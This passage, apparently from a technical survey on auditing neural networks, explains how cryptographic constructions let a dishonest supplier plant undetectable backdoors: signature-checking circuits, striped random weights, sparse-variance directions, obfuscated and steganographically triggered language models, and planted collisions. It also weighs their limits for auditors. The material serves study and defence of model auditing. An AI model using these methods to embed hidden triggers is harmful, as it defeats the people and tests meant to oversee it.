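The bound multiplies each tolerance δᵢ by the amplification of every later step. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses a bound of the same form for the effect of changing every layer of a network at once. Murray's bound on rounding has this form too, with the rounding error each layer introduces in place of δᵢ.

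A certificate that can be combined with others needs a tolerance small enough to keep the total error within the limit. For twelve steps with a tolerance of 0.01 each, the total error is at most 0.12 if no step amplifies differences. The bound rises to 41 if every step doubles them, and to about 1.1 billion if every step multiplies them by ten.

The certificate also needs an input domain that covers everything the other components can send, including their remainders. An auditor can work out the domains in order, starting with the first component. The proof about that component bounds e₁, which determines how far to widen the second component's domain, and so on. If a component has no proof, the next component's domain has to cover everything the unproved component could output.

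Finally, someone has to bound the amplification λᵢ across that domain. In the example with A, B and C, changing C's role to "add the inputs, ignore the sign and multiply by 50" would remove its remainder but make its λ 50, so the bound would be 50 × 0.02 = 1. The danger appears in the calculation whether or not C's role includes the amplification.

Exact proofs are much easier to combine. If every δᵢ is 0, the first component sends exactly what its role predicts, so the second receives exactly what its role would receive, and so on. The total error is 0 however strongly the later steps amplify differences, and the domains follow from the roles alone. This is another advantage of integer arithmetic, since floating-point rounding usually makes a remainder of exactly 0 impossible.

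### Amplification in transformers

For transformers, the available bounds on how much they can amplify errors are often too large to be useful. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models of 145 million parameters while limiting how much each layer could amplify changes. A model with a total bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. One that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, guaranteeing an output error below 0.01 would require an input error below 10⁻²⁶⁶, far smaller than the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

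The true amplification is probably far smaller than the bound. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is loose because it multiplies the worst case for each layer, even if no input could produce all of those worst cases together. A sample of activations can't replace the bound in a proof, but a verifier could get a tighter bound by analysing several layers together, though the problem to solve would be larger. Standard attention has no finite bound over unlimited inputs, so a proof must restrict the inputs to bound the amplification at all.

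### Harmless roles with a harmful combination

Even if the proofs for every component are exact and combine perfectly, they show only that the network computes what the components' described roles compute together. Suppose each of 40 neurons checks whether a different input bit has a particular value, and a last neuron outputs 1 if all 40 checks succeed. Every neuron does exactly what its role describes, so none has a hidden function, but together they recognise a 40-bit key.

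Someone therefore has to compare the combined roles with what the whole network is supposed to do. If the roles are simple enough, this comparison may be much easier than analysing the original weights. But even roles as simple as "and", "or" and "not" can be combined to express any logical formula, so in the worst case it is as hard as satisfiability.

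## Backdoors that no amount of testing can find

Hiding a trigger requires a problem that is hard on average, such as forging a digital signature. Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to prove that a dishonest supplier can add to any classifier a backdoor with a trigger that testers could not feasibly find.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A signature scheme consists of three programs:

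- Key generation produces a signing key, which the owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which anyone may see.
- Signing takes the signing key and a message, and returns a signature, which is a string of bits.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and either accepts or rejects.

In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a signature scheme based on a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To sign a one-bit message, the owner picks two long random numbers, s₀ and s₁, and publishes F(s₀) and F(s₁) as the verification key. The signature on the message 0 is s₀, and the signature on 1 is s₁. Anyone can verify a signature by applying F to it and comparing the result with the published value for that message. Longer messages need one pair for each bit. Each key is safe for only one message, because signatures on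 00 and 11 together reveal all four secret numbers, which is enough to sign 01. Later schemes can sign any number of messages with the same key.

In the usual definition of security, the attacker knows the verification key and can request signatures on any messages. The attacker must then produce a valid message-signature pair that differs from every pair received. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker succeeds with only negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once the security parameter n (roughly the length of the key) is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

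Nobody has proved that unforgeable schemes exist, but theorists had shown by 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build one.

The unforgeability of any particular signature scheme is a further assumption, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in some schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest key size, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering the signing key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme based on a different hard problem.

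In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they said the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. If a backdoor relied on a broken scheme, testers might be able to find its triggers, but the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues requires only one secure scheme.

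### What counts as undetectable

The definition compares an honest way of training a classifier with a dishonest one. It involves three programs:

Train(data) → h

Backdoor(data) → h′ and a key bk

Activate(x, bk) → x′

Train is the honest procedure and returns a classifier h that outputs 1 or −1. Backdoor returns a classifier h′ and a backdoor key. Activate uses the key to change an input x into an input x′ that is within a fixed distance γ of x and gets the opposite answer, so h′(x′) = −h′(x). In the bank example, x is a loan application that the classifier would reject, and x′ is the same application with a few digits changed. The 40-bit key does not meet this definition because it is a single input, whereas Activate has to work on every input in a stated set.

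The backdoor is undetectable if h and h′ are computationally indistinguishable. Let A be a program that examines one classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. For every efficient A, the difference

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1] |

must be negligible. A has no clean copy to compare with.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what A has access to. In the weakest version, A gets only averages, such as the classifier's accuracy. For black-box undetectability, A can run the classifier on any inputs. For white-box undetectability, A also gets the weights and architecture.

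### A signature in place of the key

Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input as a message that may have a signature attached. They divide the input into three parts: w, which is most of it; y, a single bit that states the output the attacker wants; and σ, the n bits where a signature can go. Backdoor trains h honestly, generates a pair of keys, and adds a circuit that contains the verification key. The result is

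h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ, changing at most n + 1 bits. With a 512-bit signature, activating the backdoor might change up to 513 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one step out of 255 each, which a viewer would not notice.

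If we take h as the role and h′ as the component, the remainder is 0 on every input without a valid signature. On an input with a valid signature, the remainder can have size 2, the distance between the outputs 1 and −1.

A long stored key would be enough to defeat black-box testing, but signatures also protect the backdoor from people who read the weights or intercept a triggered input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) explains why a stored key protects against neither. Storing F(key) instead, and applying F to part of each input, protects against people who read the weights but not against those who intercept a triggered input.

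| What the component stores | Can a reader of the weights find a trigger? | Can someone who has seen one triggered input make others? |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Yes | Yes |
| F(key), where F is a one-way function | No | Yes |
| The verification key of a signature scheme | No | No |

### Turning a tester into a forger

The proof that testing fails is a reduction. It shows how to turn any successful tester into a program that forges signatures. Suppose a tester can find an input on which h and h′ differ, with probability p. A forger who has been given a verification key, but not the signing key, can then do the following:

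1. Train h honestly and build h′ with the verification key inside it.
2. Run the tester on h′ until it returns an input (w, y, σ).
3. Present σ as a signature on the message (w, y).

The two classifiers differ only on inputs that pass signature verification, so whenever the tester succeeds, σ is a valid signature. The forger never requested a signature, so σ is a forgery, and the forger succeeds with probability p. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, p must be negligible.

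The forger can even show the tester all the weights of h′, because they contain the verification key but not the signing key. Searches that use the weights, such as following the slope of the output or running a verifier, therefore cannot find a trigger efficiently either.

A tester cannot notice that anything is wrong until one of its queries contains a valid signature, because h′ and h give the same answers until then. The forger can check every query with the verification key and keep any signature that passes. The tester's advantage is therefore at most the forger's chance of success, which proves that the backdoor is black-box undetectable.

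This applies only to efficient testers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that exhaustive search would find the key to the different kind of backdoor they describe. Exhaustive search would also find a signature, but for a 512-bit signature it might have to try about 10¹⁵⁴ values.

### What an intercepted trigger gives away

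Suppose the bank discovers a fraudulent loan application and realises that some of its digits are a signature. The bank can submit the same application again, but changing the applicant's name or income makes the signature invalid. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable. If the backdoor checked for a stored key instead, the bank could now trigger it on any application.

The formal definition of non-replicability has to account for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make an ordinary classifier give a different output. An attacker may be able to find these without a backdoor, so the definition compares two attackers who each look for a pair of nearby inputs with different outputs. The first can request triggered versions of any inputs but can't submit them as its answer, while the second sees only the classifier. The backdoor is non-replicable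 if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is one of the second kind whose chance of success is lower by at most a negligible amount.

To prove this for signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues let the second attacker imitate the first. The second attacker generates a new pair of keys and puts the new verification key into a copy of h′. The matching signing key lets this attacker produce every triggered input the first would have requested. The final pair of inputs cannot depend on a new signature, because that would be a forgery, so it must rely on an ordinary weakness of the classifier that the original h′ shares.

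Bogdanov and colleagues object that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether outsiders could find adversarial examples as powerful as the planted ones. If outsiders could, the key would give its holder little extra power over the classifier. The objection matters less for a claim about hidden functions, because a signature produces behaviour that h never had, while an adversarial example that already worked on h is part of the role.

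A real backdoor, discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, used the same protection. It let an attacker run commands on vulnerable servers without logging in (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024). The backdoor first checked a signature, and a post on the oss-sec mailing list called it "unreplayable". Analysts worked out the mechanism from the code, and one of them wrote a program for experimenting with it. But they did not have the private key needed to sign commands, according to a message archived by Openwall (2024), a software security project. According to the oss-sec post, the discovery seemed to have happened by chance.

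The same property has legitimate uses. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), later researchers extended the signature construction to image classifiers and connected it with watermarking and intellectual property protection. An owner could prove that a copied model is theirs by triggering a response that nobody else can produce.

### Surviving further training

A cautious buyer might train the network further to try to disrupt any backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The buyer has no inputs with valid signatures, so the checking circuit stays off during this training. If the circuit ends in a ReLU that outputs 0, small changes to the weights inside it usually don't affect the loss. The gradients of those weights are then 0, so training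 doesn't change them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that for any network N, there is a network N′ that computes the same function and that gradient descent does not change. N′ consists of three copies of N and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't change its output either. Every gradient is therefore 0. N′ is about three times as large as N and one layer deeper.

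This theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof uses units that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, and the output of such a network already stays the same under most small changes to its weights. The result also assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, but many training procedures add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would still alter N′. A buyer who finds that further training has no effect at all also has good reason to be suspicious.

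### Noticing, triggering and proving absence

The theorem does not rule out detecting the backdoor by reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the checking circuit, and *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) states that someone with the weights could inspect it directly. The circuit may still not stand out, because with some signature schemes it needs only four layers and so fits alongside a deeper network without adding to its depth. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such a circuit to look more natural than most, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built a checking circuit into transformers. People without the key cannot trigger this backdoor even with white-box access, but they may be able to detect it.

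An auditor can therefore notice a suspicious mechanism without being able to find an input that triggers it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues also treat these as separate problems in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. Proving that no trigger exists is a third task. For the signature backdoor, someone reading the weights may be able to notice the mechanism but not find a trigger, and nobody can prove that no trigger exists, because one does.

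Proving that a component has no backdoor can be infeasible even when the component is clean and its suspicious mechanism is visible. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a check that uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that expands a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. For example, suppose a component stores a 256-bit number and misbehaves only when part of its input is a 128-bit seed that generates this number.

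If the supplier generated the number from a seed, that seed is a trigger. If the number is truly random, there is almost certainly no trigger, because at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers have a seed, and the chance of picking one of them is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The auditor can see both the number and the check, but has no efficient way to tell whether the supplier generated the number from a seed.

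An efficient and sound method can therefore prove at most a negligible share of the clean components clean. A sound method never produces a proof for a component that has a trigger. If an efficient one often produced proofs for clean components, anyone could use it to tell truly random numbers from the generator's output, which would break the generator. Short proofs might still exist for these components, but no efficient program could find them.

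### Parts that nobody can activate

A signature check outputs 0 on every input an auditor can feasibly produce, so an automated search for circuits would probably discard it as irrelevant. The backdoored component satisfies even the computational guarantee that no efficient search finds an exception, and it does so even if the searcher can read the weights.

A certificate that a component has no hidden function can't ignore a part just because nobody has managed to activate it. Until someone proves a tighter bound, the certificate has to count the part's largest possible effect as a remainder. If a circuit that checks for a trigger could change the output by 2 and the tolerance is 0.01, the component fails. If the weights after the circuit limit its effect to 0.001, the component can pass whether or not a trigger exists.

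This rule will reject some clean components, including the one that stores a truly random number. It also counts against ordinary models with unused connections like those Turner and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But if the certificate exempted parts that nobody can activate, it would also exempt every signature backdoor. A supplier who believes an unexplained part does nothing can delete it and resubmit the component.

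## Backdoors that cannot be found by reading the weights

Anyone who reads the weights of a network with a signature check can see the check, even if they can't trigger it. A dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor better in random weights, because an auditor has no reason to expect one random number rather than another. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that random-looking weights can contain a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given the whole network and the training data.

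### Stripes along a secret direction

Their main example uses random Fourier features, a method for training classifiers with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i has a list of weights gᵢ, one for each of the d inputs, and an offset bᵢ between 0 and 1. The training program draws the weights at random from a bell curve, picks the offsets at random, and never changes either. It adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier's answer for an input x is the sign of

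Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is an inner product, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results.

A dishonest supplier chooses a secret list of d numbers, s, as the backdoor key. The supplier then draws the weights from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5, for every unit. Adding s to an input triggers the backdoor. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ equals ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + ⟨gᵢ, s⟩, and a cosine repeats after each full turn, so only the fractional part of ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ matters:

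cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)) if ⟨g, s⟩ is an integer

cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)) if ⟨g, s⟩ is a half-integer

For example, suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 and ⟨g, s⟩ is 2.5. The angle goes from 36° to 936°, which is two full turns plus 216°, and the cosine goes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every unit changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This works whatever output weights training produces, even if the customer insists on a training method designed to resist adversarial examples, as long as the original sum is not too close to 0.

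Each unit's weights can be plotted as a point in d-dimensional space. Weights without the backdoor form a round cloud, while backdoored weights lie on thin parallel sheets at right angles to s, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. For a key with 100 nonzero entries, the sheets are 1/20 of a standard deviation apart, so about 40 of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre. Along almost any other direction, the points appear to follow an ordinary bell curve. Someone who knows s can calculate ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for each unit and see the half-integers immediately.

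The supplier tampers only with the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, s, and then trigger the backdoor on any input. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

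### The lattice assumption

The sheets are so close together that the weights have almost the same average and spread along s as in every other direction. An auditor therefore can't find s by looking for a direction in which the weights vary unusually. The only anomaly is the fine spacing, which the auditor can see only by looking in almost exactly the right direction.

The proof that no efficient method works relies on lattices. A lattice is the set of points one can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The given vectors may be long even if the lattice contains short ones. For example, (47, 20) and (33, 14) are long, but seven times the first minus ten times the second is (−1, 0). Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions, but researchers know no efficient way to find a vector close in length to the shortest one in every lattice with hundreds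 of dimensions.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapt a theorem by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang (2021). It implies that an efficient method for telling striped weights from ordinary ones would also give an efficient way to find fairly short vectors in every lattice. So if finding such vectors is hard for even some lattices, detecting the stripes in randomly chosen weights is also hard. The theorem therefore provides a way to generate random hard cases, which NP-completeness does not.

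It follows that the backdoor is also undetectable in the whole network. Suppose someone had a program that detects backdoored networks. Given a batch of weights that may or may not be striped, they could train the output weights themselves and run the program on the finished network. The result would show whether the batch was striped, which would contradict the assumption about lattices.

The guarantee holds only against detectors with limited computing time. A moderate number of units contains enough information to reveal the stripes, so a detector with unlimited time could find them by trying every direction.

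### How much the key is worth

A backdoor key should let its holder do something that others cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that theirs does, because using it requires far smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. Bogdanov and colleagues report that this is wrong for the striped construction, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

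The classifier's formula suggests that an outsider should be able to reverse its answer within a few attempts. Changing a single input by 1 changes each inner product by one random weight, typically about 1 in size, which moves the cosine through roughly a full turn. The new cosines are almost unrelated to the old ones, so their weighted sum is about as likely to be positive as negative. The key makes a larger change, since its length is at least 2.

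The reversed answer at x + s is hardly a hidden function, because clean networks of this type reverse their answers just as easily. The result still matters for audits because it proves that weights can contain a structure that nobody can find efficiently. It does not establish whether such a structure gives its owner any real power, a question left to later constructions.

### A direction with too much variation

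Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random weights. The backdoored weights vary slightly more along a secret direction than along others. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the values that reach the ReLUs vary more, which raises the network's output.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find directions in which data vary most. In Sparse PCA, the direction has only a few nonzero entries. The detection problem is to decide which of two distributions produced a set of d-dimensional samples:

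N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

One Gaussian distribution in d dimensions has the same variance in every direction. A second has extra variance θ along a secret direction v with k nonzero entries, where k is at most about √d. If θ is small enough, random variation in the samples hides the extra variance from ordinary PCA. Checking every possible set of nonzero positions would take too long, because with d = 10,000 and k = 100 there are about 10²⁴² of them.

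The evidence that Sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, planted clique. In a social network of n people, each pair is friends with probability ½, but someone may have secretly made k of them all friends with one another. If k is well below √n, no known efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened. Theorists have proved that a fast detector for Sparse PCA, in the right range of θ, could be used to build a fast detector for planted cliques.

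### Obfuscated networks

Both constructions need networks with random weights and a single hidden layer. Program obfuscation removes these restrictions. It makes a program's code impossible to understand without changing what the program does. The usual formal version, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

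Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating their signature check but concluded that this guarantee was too weak to make the check undetectable. If only dishonest suppliers obfuscate, an auditor can treat obfuscation as a warning sign. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data.

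Under that assumption, they prove that a supplier can plant a backdoor that is non-replicable and undetectable even with white-box access, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can make the trigger's change to each input arbitrarily small and bring the output arbitrarily close to a chosen value.

The proof uses the pseudorandom generator described earlier, in a component that stores a number and misbehaves only on a seed that generates it. It has two steps:

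1. If the stored number is truly random, it almost certainly has no seed. The component then behaves exactly like a clean one on every input, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable.
2. If the supplier replaces the random number with one generated from a seed, no efficient algorithm can notice the change.

Together, these steps show that nobody can efficiently distinguish an obfuscated clean network from an obfuscated backdoored one.

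Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by using steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The delivered model contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a prompt with the hidden message activates the malicious one. This version loses non-replicability, so anyone who extracts the message from a prompt can reuse it.

The main limitation is the amount of computation required. Bogdanov and colleagues judge these constructions far from practical and the honest networks contrived. A customer can also refuse obfuscated networks. Anyone who wants a proof about components would probably have to refuse them, because obfuscation conceals the role of each component, which is where such a proof would start.

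### Image classifiers that someone has already trained

In May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extended the Sparse PCA approach to ordinary image classifiers, including vision transformers. Trained weights follow no known distribution, so the paper defines a clean network as the original classifier with Gaussian noise added to some weights in the last layers. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus an extra component along a secret sparse direction. Even someone who has the original weights can't detect the backdoor by subtracting them, because deciding whether the remainder is pure noise is the Sparse PCA problem.

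The paper argues that the noise is too small to change the classifier's answers, so the reference model is as clean as the original and any correct detector must accept it. Since no efficient detector can reliably distinguish backdoored models from reference models, one that rejects backdoored models must reject reference models about as often. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that such noise-added models do not occur naturally.

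The theorem is still true, but the objection makes it less important in practice. No efficient detector can correctly classify every network, including those with added noise. But a website that distributes models could reject any network that shows signs of added noise, which would do little harm to honest suppliers because they have no reason to add it.

The reference model may not be entirely clean either. The proof covers only inputs for which the original classifier scores its answer above the alternatives by a sufficient margin. In experiments, the two models gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the architecture and dataset. Since a trigger is an unusual input, matching answers on most images do not rule out a hidden function created by the noise.

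A simple accuracy test would have exposed the backdoor in some of the networks. The reference version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 86.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs, but the backdoored version classified only 78.3% correctly. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could require at least 85% and catch most of the backdoored copies. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and evidently does not yet apply to ResNet-18. The vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

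The paper also tested three existing detectors, which look for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger. It measured each detector's advantage, which is the share of backdoored models it flagged minus the share of reference models it flagged. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and guessing averages 0.

| Detector | Mean advantage | Highest advantage in one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.14 | 0.20 |
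| FeatureRE | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| UNICORN | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.50 |

These numbers are imprecise because each setting had only ten pairs of models. The scores are absolute differences, so even random guessing usually gives a positive score. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16, slightly more than Neural Cleanse achieved. UNICORN's best result was more substantial. In that setting, it flagged nine of ten backdoored models and four of ten reference models. The experiment shows that these tools are unreliable against this backdoor, but ruling out better tools requires the Sparse PCA assumption.

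Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference model, but they do not fully prove that their backdoor is undetectable. They amplify a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, rather than a random one. An auditor can estimate that direction, so the Sparse PCA theorem does not apply. They conjecture that detection is still impractical, because trained weights naturally contain many strong directions. Their argument also assumes that the auditor cannot train a clean network for comparison.

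The experiments show that part of the effect does not come from the planted change. In a vision transformer trained on photographs, a trigger that made the network classify cars as trucks worked on 95% of images in the backdoored network and 91% in the clean one, so most of that weakness was already there. In one trained on blood-cell images, however, the trigger made the backdoored network mistake one cell type for another 89% of the time and never fooled the clean network.

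### Collisions that honest networks also contain

A test with unlimited computing time could detect every backdoor described so far. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published one that is statistically undetectable, meaning that even such a test can hardly distinguish backdoored networks from networks without a backdoor.

This backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, which they call a collision. Collisions matter in systems that turn images into lists of numbers and compare the lists, because such a system would treat two different images as a match. The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

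- The first layer is a random matrix with bell-curve entries, which compresses n inputs into m numbers and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz: they can neither stretch nor shrink the difference between two inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The second constraint excludes ordinary ReLUs, because they erase the differences between negative numbers by turning them all into 0. It allows leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead. It also excludes later layers that compress, which most classifiers need to reduce their activations to a few class scores.

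The supplier generates the first layer together with a key z, a list of n numbers that are each 1 or −1. Adding z to any input x gives an input with almost the same output. The backdoor's strength is a ratio. Its numerator is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, and its denominator is the largest difference that the key ever leaves. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner a real advantage. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem states that

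total variation distance ≤ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a difference. The first bound needs no unproved assumption. The second relies on lattices.

Suppose the first layer compresses a million inputs into 1,000 numbers. The total variation distance is then about 0.03, so even an auditor with unlimited computation would do only slightly better than a coin toss. The strength is about 10²⁹⁶/β. With the usual setting for leaky ReLUs, each layer can multiply β by 100, so ten layers could reduce the strength to about 10²⁷⁶.

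A simple test for the key is to add up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. Planting the key removes almost all variation in one direction, which lowers the expected sum by about m. But the sum has a standard deviation of about √(2mn) in honest networks, so the drop is only √(m/(2n)) standard deviations, or about 0.02 in the example. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no other test can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

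### Why absence cannot be proved even for clean networks

This result means that the claim "this network has no such collisions" is false even for nearly all honest networks. A test could check whether any list of 1s and −1s works as a key. It might take longer than the age of the universe, but the bound from total variation distance applies to slow tests too. Every backdoored network has a key, so the test is positive for all of them. If the total variation distance is 0.03, the test must also be positive for at least 97% of honest networks.

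These keys exist because the first layer compresses each of the 2ⁿ lists of 1s and −1s into only m numbers. When n is much larger than m, there are so many lists that some of them produce m numbers that are all almost exactly 0. Adding such a list to an input barely changes the output. An honest supplier's network therefore has keys too, but the supplier does not know any of them.

A sound verifier would therefore have to reject honest networks of this kind along with backdoored ones. A verifier with unlimited time would find a key in both, so finding one would not show that the supplier had planted it. The only difference is that the dishonest supplier knows a key, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the weights.

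Whether a collision counts as a hidden function depends on the role. If the first layer's role is "multiply by this matrix", its remainder is 0 and we learn nothing from the proof. Engineers use random compression because it roughly preserves distances, so a more useful role is "keep different inputs apart". Adding a typical list of 1s and −1s to an input moves the first layer's output by about √(mn), or roughly 32,000 in the example, while adding a key barely moves it. So in nearly every network built without a backdoor, this layer still violates its role on some inputs.

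The striped weights create a different difficulty. Nearly all clean networks have no stripes, but an efficient and sound method could prove the absence of stripes for only a negligible share of them, for the same reason as with the stored random number and its seed.

A design whose first layer does not compress its input can make the claim about collisions both true and provable. A standard calculation on that layer's matrix gives the smallest factor by which the layer can scale the difference between two inputs. When that factor is well above 0, distinct whole-number inputs must produce outputs that stay apart. The second constraint already limits how much the later layers can shrink differences.

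In their experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues planted much closer collisions than the theorem covers. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted key gave a difference of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached 0.03. They put the strength at about 10⁹. For an honest matrix of that size, the expected number of equally good keys is about 10⁻⁶¹, so an exhaustive search would tell a planted matrix from an honest one. They think no efficient test can, but they have not proved it. Such a collision is a hidden function that clean networks lack, so it is again meaningful to claim that a network has no hidden function, though perhaps impossible to prove it efficiently.

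They also trained a network on images of clothing, whose first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. The formula gives a total variation distance of about 0.57 for those sizes, which would guarantee very little. They leave a precise estimate to future work.

### How far to trust the assumptions

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and the consequences of a false one would depend on the backdoor.

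| Backdoor | Assumption | Consequence of a fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Striped weights | Short lattice vectors are hard to find | Auditors might detect the stripes |
| Extra variance in random or trained networks | Sparse PCA is hard | Auditors could detect the extra variance |
| Obfuscated networks | One-way functions and obfuscation are secure | Auditors might detect the hidden check |
| Collisions | Short lattice vectors are hard to find | Outsiders might find collisions, in honest networks too |

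In the last case, auditors would still be unable to tell which networks had a planted key.

The lattice assumption has the best support. Cryptographers have examined it closely because it underlies much of post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand quantum computers. Two of the three post-quantum standards the United States published in 2024 rely on lattices. The theorems also require the problem to be hard only for some lattices, which is a weaker requirement than the security of one particular scheme. HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude weakened in July 2026, also used lattices but relied on a more specialised problem.

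Sparse PCA has weaker support. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards 0 as networks grow, not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. The paper notes that algorithms faster than exhaustive search already exist for Sparse PCA, and that the planted clique conjecture is no stronger. Much of the evidence that these problems are hard is that nobody has found a fast algorithm. That evidence is less reassuring since AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis in 2026.

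Indistinguishability obfuscation has candidate constructions, but their security depends on several assumptions at once. A flaw in any of these assumptions could remove the basis for Kalavasis and colleagues' result.

Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme, and that nobody expected them to. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses mentioned earlier, which they had found while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Their statement is indirect evidence for the lattice assumption, because a fast way to find short vectors in every lattice would also threaten those standards. But the companies have not published their methods, so outside researchers can't judge whether the methods might extend to lattices. The announcement does not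 address planted cliques or obfuscation.

Even if a theorem's assumption is true, the backdoor in a particular network may still be detectable, because the theorems only describe what happens as the problem grows. Designers of encryption standards choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would take, but nobody has done this for most of these backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues made a start by running LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 inputs. LLL can recover a planted key if the collision is extremely close, but it failed when the collision was less close.

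An auditor who suspects striped weights can keep a copy of the network and test it again if someone finds a better lattice algorithm. A better algorithm would not help with collisions within the range of the theorem, because the weights do not contain enough information to identify a dishonest supplier.

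## Where detection remains possible

The undetectable backdoors described so far all need an attacker who can edit the network, choose its random weights or obfuscate the whole program. The defender also has to judge the network without a particular input to examine. Detection is sometimes possible when the attacker has less control, or when the defender only has to judge a particular input.

### A game with a random trigger

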